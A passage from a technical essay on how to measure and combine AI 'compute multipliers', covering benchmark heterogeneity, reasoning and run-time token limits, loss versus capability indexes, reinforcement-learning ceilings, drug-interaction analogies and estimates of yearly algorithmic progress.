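If all six true multipliers were equal and the errors independent, Q would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time. Q is 59, so one multiplier can't describe all six benchmarks. The overall average of 3.9x matches none of them. Within each kind of task, Q is 2.5, below the 5% threshold of 6.0.

As with parallel curves, passing this test may only mean that the data are noisy, so the team also needs an equivalence test. The largest difference within coding is between 10x and 6x, a ratio of 1.7 (90% interval 0.98 to 2.9). The coding benchmarks therefore pass an equivalence test with a threefold margin but not a twofold one, as do the knowledge benchmarks. The team could report "about 8x on coding, from 6x to 10x across three benchmarks, and about 2x on knowledge, from 1.5x to 2.5x".

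The errors in the six multipliers are partly correlated, because every benchmark uses the same trained models. If an unlucky random seed makes one reference model worse at everything, all six multipliers rise. Treating the errors as independent then overstates the noise in the differences between them and can hide a real disagreement. The team can avoid this by resampling whole training runs and keeping all the scores from each run together.

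Poor tuning can also shift all the multipliers together, so they can agree and still be wrong. The risk is greatest in small models. In experiments with models of 4 to 34 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues could not see a scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each scale, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

If the three coding benchmarks were a random sample of coding tasks, a 95% prediction interval for the multiplier on an untested coding task would run from about 2x to 28x. With ten benchmarks and the same spread, the interval would run from about 4x to 14x.

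## Gains from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools

Developers use reinforcement learning to build models that reason before they answer, and these models write thousands of tokens of working where older ones wrote a few sentences. This uses more computation per question, so performance depends on run-time compute as well as training compute, but a compute multiplier measures only training compute. The closest pharmacological case is an old drug taken with a second drug, where the effect depends on the dose of the second.

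### Curves of equal performance

Suppose the technique in the toy case is reasoning training. The reference model answers within 1,000 tokens and scores 60%. The new model also scores 60% with 1,000 tokens but scores higher when allowed to write more. Both methods gain ten points for every tenfold increase in training compute, so their scaling curves are parallel at any fixed number of tokens.

| Tokens per answer | New model's score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Multiplier | Training compute the new method needs for 67% |
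|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 1x | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 67% | 5x | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 100,000 | 72% | 16x | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 25x | 2.0 × 10²³ |

The first and last columns describe a curve of equal performance, on which every point is a different way to score 67%. With tokens on the horizontal axis and training compute on the vertical, both logarithmic, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. The first tenfold increase in tokens replaces 5x training compute, the second replaces 3.2x and the third only 1.6x. At any point, the exchange rate is

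(points gained per tenfold increase in tokens) ÷ (points gained per tenfold increase in training compute)

which here falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and then 0.2.

Pharmacologists draw the same kind of curve, called an isobole, for two drugs given together. If one drug were a dilution of the other, the isobole would be a straight line on linear axes, because a milligram of one would always replace the same amount of the other. Tokens do not replace training compute at a fixed rate like this. The rate probably also depends on the model, since Epoch AI notes that reasoning training relies on a strong pretrained model to be effective.

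All four multipliers in the table are correct, so a claim that a method is "worth 5x" is incomplete without the number of tokens. The reference method should get the same number of tokens and a fair chance to use them. For example, a model without reasoning training can use them to generate many answers and take a majority vote. If this raised the reference score by three points at 10,000 tokens, the new method's lead would shrink from seven points to four, and its multiplier from 5x to 2.5x.

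Adding training and inference compute together does not give a single number either, because the sum depends on how often people use the model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If both models follow the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the reasoning model, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, has about 91 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The reference model that matches it took five times as much training compute and is more than twice as large, but it uses only 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for its 1,000 tokens. After about 2.8 billion answers, the reasoning model's extra inference compute equals the training compute it saved. A developer with a popular product could reach that number of answers quickly, but a developer that needs the model for a few thousand research problems would never reach it.

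### How run-time limits change measured capability

Evaluators have to limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how scores changed as it raised that limit. It tested agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. On two software engineering benchmarks, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's own narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least ten million tokens, and some of these tasks required up to 50 million.

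AISI also estimated time horizons, here the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. A twentyfold increase in tokens therefore made the horizon about seven times as long, without any further training.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a token limit of 50 million than with one of 2.5 million. At that rate, two models whose horizons differ by a factor of four at the lower limit would differ by a factor of about nine at the higher one. Any training-compute multiplier between them would probably also change with the limit, and an evaluator who tested at only one limit would not notice.

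A low token limit affects long tasks first. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need for it. An agent that fails a long task may therefore be capable of it but have run out of tokens.

More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest benefits where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and suggests that gains are small where feedback is weak. On a benchmark like HealthBench, the exact token limit hardly matters once it is high enough, so a compute multiplier does not need to specify it.

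The number of tokens also doesn't fully describe the second input. An agent can use ten million tokens on one long attempt, with time to find and correct mistakes, or on ten attempts of one million each. The two methods use the same number of tokens but can give different scores, so anyone reporting a multiplier should state which one the evaluator used.

### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

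Pretraining loss leaves out run-time compute, because it is measured before the model has learned to reason at length. Recent figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show how much this omission matters. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, lists the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column gives Epoch AI's own scores for the same models, rounded.

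| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | similar for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | similar | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | similar | 140 | 142 |

"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so their losses are not comparable. Epoch AI scaled its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to the profile *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The two columns still agree to within about two points and rank OpenAI's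 models in the same order.

o3 scores 18 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, but their losses differ by only 0.002. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A multiplier calculated from loss would miss nearly all of the gain, and could even fall below 1, implying that reinforcement learning wasted compute. Suppose o1 started from GPT-4o's pretrained model, as Epoch AI thinks likely, and its reasoning training added 10% to the training compute, about the most Epoch AI considers likely. The loss stays the same, so the multiplier is 1/1.1, or 0.91.

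GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 9 to 12 points lower on the index. It therefore has more effective compute than o3 when measured by loss but less when measured by the index, and no rescaling of either measure can remove this disagreement. A forecaster has to choose between the two measures before calculating effective compute.

Pretraining methods can also improve while loss stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely after pretraining. But a multiplier compares the compute used to reach equal results, so if OpenAI reached GPT-4's loss with a fifth of GPT-4's compute, its pretraining methods improved fivefold, which the loss figures alone would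 not show.

The figures have other weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test text. Mowshowitz says OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, and the lack of a correction would affect comparisons with GPT-4 more than those among the later models in the table. Newer models may also be trained on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular.

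Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, calculated the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. The models had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and he adjusted the loss for differences between tokenizers. He predicted each model's index score from this loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. This was 52% of the yearly rise among the best open reasoning models, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

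A multiplier based on loss would therefore leave out about half of the improvement in these models. The result was similar for web text, code and other material, which suggests that the focus on code does not explain the gap. Ivanov is unsure whether the share is the same for the leading closed models. The release date also reflects everything apart from loss that changed over time, so the 6.9 points cannot all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

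Loss can also mislead in the opposite direction. Ivanov imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses the same example to argue that developers could get around a limit on loss.

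### METR's explanation

A second disagreement appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but capability indexes showed no matching change. Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict text. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores even if the loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two skills has varied over time among OpenAI's models. The Epoch index and METR's own capability index both allow flexible use of output tokens, so their scores reflect both skills.

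The researchers call this a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. The explanation fits the table of losses well for 2024 and 2025, since o1 and o3 owed much of their advantage to long reasoning. It is less clear whether it also fits 2026. A direct test would measure every model on the same benchmarks with a short, fixed limit on output. If the explanation is right, those scores should follow the loss more closely than the published index does.

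A multiplier based on loss covers only the first skill, while one based on an index covers both. The index-based multiplier also depends on how many tokens each model used, so a forecaster cannot apply it to a product with a different token limit.

### Putting a compute value on reasoning training

An index allows a rough estimate of how much training compute a reasoning model's gain is worth. For Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 to the index on Ho and colleagues' scale, where GPT-4o and GPT-5 are 0.88 apart. On the public scale those two models are about 21 points apart, so a tenfold increase is worth roughly 9.4 points. Dividing the gains in Epoch AI's scores by this slope gives the following multipliers:

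| Comparison | Gain on the index | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 | 5x |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 6x |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 13.9 | 30x |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 18.3 | 88x |

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were worth about 10x pretraining compute, which is near the low end of this range. The DeepSeek comparison is the cleanest of the four, because both models came from the same pretrained model and the company released them less than a month apart. OpenAI had nearly a year between GPT-4o and o3 to make other improvements.

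These figures are all imprecise. The highest-scoring Llama model on the index, Llama 4 Maverick, has 133 points, fewer than any of the reasoning models, so every row extrapolates the Llama trend. With a slope of 14 points instead of 9.4, the last figure would fall from 88x to 20x. The 90% interval for GPT-4o's score, from 124.2 to 130.7, alone corresponds to almost a fivefold range in compute. Because the tests had different limits on output, the calculation also cannot separate the effect of better training from that of more tokens.

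Reinforcement learning also adds to the new method's training compute. The correction for this was small for the first reasoning models, but it has not always been small. In an example from Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 training steps. Those steps used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so counting them would lower a multiplier of 5 to about 4.2.

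How a developer spends compute can matter more than the total. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, yet GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the public index. Epoch AI also believes that performance would have barely changed if OpenAI had spent o1's additional compute on pretraining GPT-4o further. At that point, an operation of reinforcement learning improved performance far more than an operation of pretraining, but that advantage may not last as developers do more reinforcement learning.

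### Recipes with different ceilings

Gains from reinforcement learning tend to level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how performance grows during this stage. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the score at the start, A the ceiling, M the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness. Apart from the starting score, this is the Hill curve that pharmacologists use for drugs.

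They found that training recipes differ in their ceilings. Many choices, such as the order of the training problems, mostly affected how efficiently a model approached its ceiling rather than the ceiling itself. If two recipes differ only in M, their curves are parallel and one multiplier describes the gain. If they differ in the ceiling, A, no amount of reinforcement learning with the lower-ceiling recipe matches the best results of the other.

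An invented example shows how a small experiment can mislead. Both recipes start at 20% and have B = 1. The old recipe has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 10²¹ FLOP. The new one has a ceiling of 70% but needs three times as much compute to reach its halfway point.

| Score to reach | Old recipe (FLOP) | New recipe (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 0.5 |
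| 50% | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| 55% | 7.0 × 10²¹ | 7.0 × 10²¹ | 1.0 |
| 59% | 3.9 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 65% | never | 2.7 × 10²² | none |

A team that stopped at 50% would reject the better recipe. Khatri and colleagues warn of this, having seen methods that looked better in small runs fall behind once the curves were extrapolated. The ceiling is also hard to estimate from runs that end well below it, because a high ceiling with a late halfway point can produce almost the same early curve as a lower ceiling with an earlier halfway point.

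"Never" in the last row applies to a single pretrained model. A larger pretrained model may have a higher ceiling under the old recipe. If one with five times the pretraining compute could reach 65% with that recipe, the gain would equal a finite multiple of total training compute, even though no multiple of reinforcement-learning compute would match it for the original model. Anyone stating the gain as a multiple therefore has to specify which kind of compute the reference method may increase and what stays fixed.

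### Tasks with no compute equivalent

Some tasks are beyond the reference method at every scale tested. Suppose a developer has trained reference models with up to 10²⁶ FLOP and none can complete a certain task, while a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can. If the reference method does not get worse with scale, the multiplier is more than 100x, but these results set no upper limit on it.

Even the lower bound requires enough attempts. A reference model that fails all 20 of 20 similar tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the new model solves four of the 20, chance alone would produce a difference that large slightly more than 5% of the time, so it has to solve five before the developer can say with 95% confidence that it is better.

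The run-time limit can also make a task look impossible when it isn't. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of ten million tokens would have recorded failure for every model, and might have concluded that the task needed a new training method. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Before reporting a bound of "more than 100x", a developer should therefore give the reference models at least as many tokens as the new model used.

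Tools raise a harder problem, because a tool can supply something that training cannot. Epoch AI shows that o3 does much better with tools than without them, although its training compute is the same. Part of such a gain may be equivalent to more training compute. A larger model makes fewer arithmetic errors, so at some scale it might match a smaller one with a calculator. But today's share prices, the contents of a private database and the current date needed for Toolformer's questions have to come from outside the model. We therefore know in advance that the right entry for such questions is "no equivalent".

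Results with no equivalent in training compute should not be averaged in as very large multipliers. Statistical methods for lower bounds assume that every gain has a finite value that the experiment failed to reach. That is reasonable for a task that a larger reference model might complete, but wrong for a question about this morning's news. Replacing "no equivalent" with 100x or 1,000x would make the average depend on an arbitrary choice. A developer whose new system has web search could instead report "8x on 40 of the 50 tasks, with at most 100,000 tokens per task for both methods; no equivalent on the 10 that need current information".

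## Combining multipliers and deriving yearly rates of progress

Forecasters multiply compute multipliers together, either across techniques that developers use at the same time or across successive years. A forecast of 3x a year for ten years comes to about 59,000x. The product is exact only if every multiplier refers to the same level of performance and each gain comes on top of the ones before it.

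### Chaining at one level of performance

Let C₀(P), C₁(P) and C₂(P) be the training compute that three successive methods need to reach performance P. Then

C₀(P)/C₁(P) × C₁(P)/C₂(P) = C₀(P)/C₂(P)

because C₁(P) cancels. This holds for curves of any shape, as long as P is the same in both ratios.

In practice, researchers compare each method with its predecessor at the performance level current at the time. In the version of the toy case where the new method gains 14 points for every tenfold increase in compute and the old one gains 10, the new method is worth 5x at a score of 67%. A year later, a third method reaches 81% with a third of the compute that the second one needs. Multiplying the two published figures gives 15x. But at 81% the second method is worth 12.6x over the first, so the third is worth 38x. The 15x combines the compute developers saved on the models they were building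 each year, while the 38x is how many times more compute the oldest method would need to reach today's level.

When slopes are unequal, the share of progress credited to compute or to methods also depends on which is changed first. A developer who moves from the old method at 10²⁴ FLOP to the second method at 10²⁵ FLOP gains 21 points. If the developer increases compute first, compute adds 10 points and the method adds 11, but if the developer changes the method first, the method adds 7 and compute adds 14. The method's share is therefore either 52% or 33%, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two orders.

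### Techniques that interact

To test whether gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements one at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss all of them could reach.

| Change | Multiplier when tested alone |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
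| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying these effects gives 3.55x, but reversing all the changes at once reduced compute efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. For the full change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the individual gains multiply to 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

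These two comparisons are not independent. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 leaves 6.1x for the step from the LSTM to the early Transformer, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 leaves 5.9x, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same few changes made since 2017. The size of the shortfall also depends on taking the 1.33x from the fitted lines. The single-change figures come from individual training curves, which give 2.7x for the combined changes, much closer to 3.55x. The experiment is good evidence that the gains don't multiply exactly, but weaker evidence that multiplying them overstates the combined gain nearly threefold.

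Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a modern car, which might run far worse than a Model T if given a Model T's engine, because its other parts don't suit that engine. Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss with neither of two techniques, 90 with either one, and 50 with both. Removing either technique from the full model raises the compute needed from 50 to 90, so each appears to give a 1.8x gain, and multiplying the two gives 3.2x. Adding either one to the bare model gives a gain of only 1.1x, which suggests 1.2x for the pair. The pair's actual gain is 2x, and adding or removing the techniques one after the other and multiplying the gains gives the same figure (for example, 100/90 × 90/50).

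The errors reverse when two techniques fix the same weakness. Suppose either one alone lowers the compute needed from 100 to 60, and both together lower it to 50, a 2x gain. Multiplying the gains measured by removing each technique gives an estimate of 1.4x for the pair, while multiplying those measured by adding each one gives 2.8x. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore overstate or understate their combined effect, depending on the techniques and on whether researchers added or removed them.

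A grid of experiments like Patel and Han's avoids the guesswork, because it allows a direct comparison between the newest model recipe on the newest text and the oldest recipe on the oldest text. If their gains of 12.0x for data and 3.7x for models multiply, the total from 2019 to 2025 is 44x, or about 1.9x a year. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from models, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. But gains that multiply add up on a logarithmic scale, where data contributed 1.9 times as much as models, or about two thirds of the total.

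### The same problem in drug mixtures

Pharmacologists need a rule that predicts the combined effect of two drugs without an interaction before they can say that the drugs interact. If the dose-response curves are parallel, they can convert one drug's dose into an equivalent dose of the other, add the doses and read the effect off either curve. For the two imaginary painkillers with different Hill coefficients, the predicted effect depends on which drug's dose is converted.

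Suppose a patient takes 10 mg of the standard drug and 2 mg of the new one, each of which alone produces half the maximum effect. Converting the new drug gives 20 mg of the standard, which produces 67% of the maximum. Converting the standard drug gives 4 mg of the new one, which produces 80%. A rule named after the pharmacologist Siegfried Loewe treats the drugs alike by requiring

d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1

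where d₁ and d₂ are the doses taken, and D₁ and D₂ are the doses of each drug that would produce the combined effect alone. It predicts 72%. If the measured effect were 75%, the drugs would seem to strengthen each other by Loewe's rule and to weaken each other by conversion into the new drug.

AI techniques raise the same question when their multipliers vary with scale. Suppose one technique is worth 5x at every scale, and another is worth 2x at 10²² FLOP and doubles in value with every tenfold increase in compute. Multiplying their values at 10²² FLOP gives 10x. But if the first technique makes the run equivalent to one of 5 × 10²² FLOP, the second should be valued at that larger scale, where it is worth about 3.2x, and the pair is worth about 16x. A team that measures 13x for the pair has to choose between these two rules before it can say whether the techniques help or hinder each other,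 because 13x is above the first estimate and below the second.

### Yearly rates from published models

Most yearly rates are estimated from data on published models rather than from controlled experiments. Researchers collect each model's release date, training compute and results, then fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date. The fit estimates how much performance improves with compute, and how much it improves each year at the same compute. Together, these two estimates give the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed result.

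*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) applied this approach to hundreds of language models. It estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling about every eight months, or growing 2.8x a year.

Over that period, budgets and methods improved together, so the data mostly show their combined effect. Bias can also arise among models released at the same time. If developers with unusually good methods also train unusually large models, the equation attributes part of the methods' effect to compute and understates progress. It overstates progress if good methods let developers use smaller training runs. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for such correlations may lower the estimated total by about a factor of ten. That would reduce the total to roughly 2,200x and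 the yearly rate from 2.8x to about 2.2x.

Gundlach and colleagues instead built up a total from individual changes, extrapolating their scaling experiments to a typical 2023 budget and adding a 2x estimate from the literature for mixture-of-experts designs:

| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
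| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined gain from the whole list might be only about 20x, less than the 32x that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of Moore's law.

The reconstructed total of 3,360x is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate of 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the difference. Their sensitivity range of 485x to 35,860x includes both the 2024 estimate and the lower figure implied by Whitfill's correction, so the reconstruction can't be used to choose between them. The quoted yearly rates of 2.8x and 2.1x aren't quite comparable because they imply different periods. Reaching 22,000x takes 9.6 years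 at 2.8x a year, while reaching 3,360x takes about 11 years at 2.1x. Over 11 years, the two totals correspond to 2.5x and 2.1x a year.

### Progress relative to what

If a multiplier grows with scale, measuring against a fixed old reference can show rapid progress even when nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows every year. The multiplier rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2x relative to dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, so the yearly rate with that reference is 0%.

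The 63% comes entirely from larger budgets, which increase the advantage Transformers already had. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1x a year for the compute of notable models. With that rate and their published exponents, the formula for unequal exponents gives 73% a year if the budget is for the Transformer and 48% if it is for the LSTM.

Some of the measured progress is still real. A developer with a fixed budget of 10²² FLOP would have gained a great deal by switching from LSTMs to Transformers. But it could make the switch only once, and the advantage would not have kept growing while the budget stayed the same.

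The distortion is smaller if developers update the reference often. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether AI systems that improve AI methods could set off runaway progress without more computing power. In his invented example, mixture of experts is worth 1.1x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4x at 10²⁵. A company that compared its models at both ends of that range would wrongly attribute a 3.6-fold rise to new ideas. If the value grows smoothly and training compute grows 4.5x a year, the rise over six months is only about 9%. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and concludes that dependence on scale barely inflates their figures. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

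### From a capability index to a yearly rate

Ho and colleagues estimated a yearly rate from their capability index. They assume that a model's capability θ rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of its training compute F:

θ = k·ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. An older model with compute F₀ matches a newer one with compute F₁ when k·ln F₀ = k·ln F₁ + Δb, so

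F₀/F₁ = exp(Δb/k)

The estimates of k come from families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. With k = 0.18 and Δb = 0.30, from the first Llama family, the gain is exp(1.67), or about 5x a year. With k = 0.20 and Δb = 0.26, from Llama 2, it is about 4x. The average k of 0.168 gives about 6x.

Changing k also changes Δb. The index of the most capable models rose by about 0.55 a year, and this rise is the sum of the gain from more compute, k·ln G, and the gain from better methods, Δb. G is the yearly growth in training compute. Substituting for Δb gives

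yearly gain = exp(0.55/k) / G

With G = 4.5, this formula reproduces the published estimates closely:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Published yearly gain | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 22x |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 6x | 5.9x |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x | 4.7x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 3.5x |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7x | 2.7x |

Every row describes the same rise in capability, and nearly all the variation comes from k. With a smaller k, extra compute helps less, so better methods must account for more of the rise, and each point of the rise corresponds to more compute. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it. They expect the value from all models to be too high, because larger models are usually newer and use better methods. When they fitted compute and date together, they got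 20x a year, with an interval from 7x to 40x.

The conversion also assumes k stays the same as methods improve, so that each year's improvement shifts the whole line sideways. Ho and colleagues warn that the true rate might be higher at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but say they lacked the data to test this.

### Catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the rate at which later developers reduce the compute needed for a capability that already exists. To measure it, Ho and colleagues took narrow bands of scores on their index, found the first model in each band, and fitted a line through the later models that each used less compute than any before them in that band. The estimates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, and the researchers consider the method quite unreliable.

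An online analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 applied a similar method to another index and estimated a rate of about 60x a year. This was a weighted average over many score levels, and the median across levels was 16x. One critic objected that two large, inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result, because almost any later model looks efficient in comparison. Removing them lowered the average only to 44x and left the median unchanged, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic also objected that the rates at individual levels, which ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, varied too widely to support a precise average, and this objection still stands.

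Release dates can distort such estimates badly. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating this fivefold reduction as one month of algorithmic progress would imply a yearly rate of 5¹², or about 240 million times. Errors in the compute estimates matter too, because the method selects the models with the lowest estimates.

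Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier. Later developers can train on the outputs of stronger models, and they know in advance that the result is possible. Reasoning models also reach old scores with less training compute by using more run-time compute. A catch-up rate is therefore useful for forecasting how soon a smaller company can reproduce today's best model, but it would be a mistake to multiply a leading developer's planned budget by it.

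### Recent evidence from inside the companies

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. Converting these rates into compute requires the slope of OpenAI's scaling curve on the same test text, which the published losses do not provide. The table gives an illustrative conversion, using the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on web text and a starting loss of 0.90, close to that of GPT-4o.

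| Assumed irreducible loss | Yearly growth in effective compute, old trend | New trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3x | 7.7x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 200x |
| 0.7 | 3.5x | 12 million x |

The figures for the new trend differ by a factor of more than a million, so the published losses give no usable compute equivalent. Even an exact figure would include the growth in OpenAI's actual pretraining compute, which would have to be divided out to isolate the contribution of better methods. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing each model's training compute and the losses of a few models trained with the same recipe on different amounts of compute.

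The new trend may also not be a steady rate. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. If both accounts are right, much of the faster fall comes from a backlog of earlier research, and extrapolating it for several years would overstate progress. gw does not claim to know this, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it.

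Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. A yearly gain calculated from public estimates would be too low by a factor of 1.7 if the estimates were three times too high for the newest models and correct for models from two years earlier.

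Kaplan's statement is compatible with Patel and Han's finding that most pretraining progress comes from data. Gains that actual compute doesn't explain can come from a better network, better text or better reinforcement learning, and forecasters often call all such gains algorithmic. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most progress to the Transformer, but their analysis starts in 2012 and they did no experiments with data. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, when the Transformer already existed. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so their shares for data and models may not hold for the much larger runs that Kaplan describes.

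### Errors that forecasts inherit

Uncertainty in the yearly rate causes less error in a capability forecast if the rate and the slope k come from the same fit. On the index used by Ho and colleagues, a k of 0.12 goes with a gain of 22x a year, and a k of 0.22 with 2.7x. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, effective compute rises over three years by a factor of about a million with the first pair and 1,800 with the second. Converting back to capability with the matching k gives the same rise of 1.65 points for both, because both pairs describe the same historical trend.

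Taking the multiplier and the slope from different sources removes this protection. A forecaster who combined the published 20x from the Llama 3.1 fit with a slope of 0.22 from the fit to all models would predict a rise of 0.99 a year, almost double the observed rate. Combining the 2.7x with a slope of 0.12 would give 0.30. This mistake can go unnoticed because "effective compute" looks like the same quantity in every paper.

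The choice of k matters more when a forecast departs from past conditions. If training compute stopped growing, the index would rise by 0.37 a year with a k of 0.12, but by only 0.22 with a k of 0.22. Both figures assume that methods keep improving at the same pace as before. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that without growing training compute, progress might be much slower if it depends on methods that only help at new scales. He counts METR's statement that it saw "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as evidence against this possibility.

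Small differences in slope also compound over several tenfold increases in compute. If a method's scaling exponent is 10% larger than the reference method's, a 5x multiplier grows to 20x after six such increases, even if the 5x was measured precisely.

Forecasters also multiply gains from different stages of training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, multiplied 3x a year for training algorithms by another 3x for post-training. The product is exact only if both figures refer to the same performance measure at the same level. If the first describes pretraining loss and the second describes benchmark scores, their product is not a valid multiplier for either measure.

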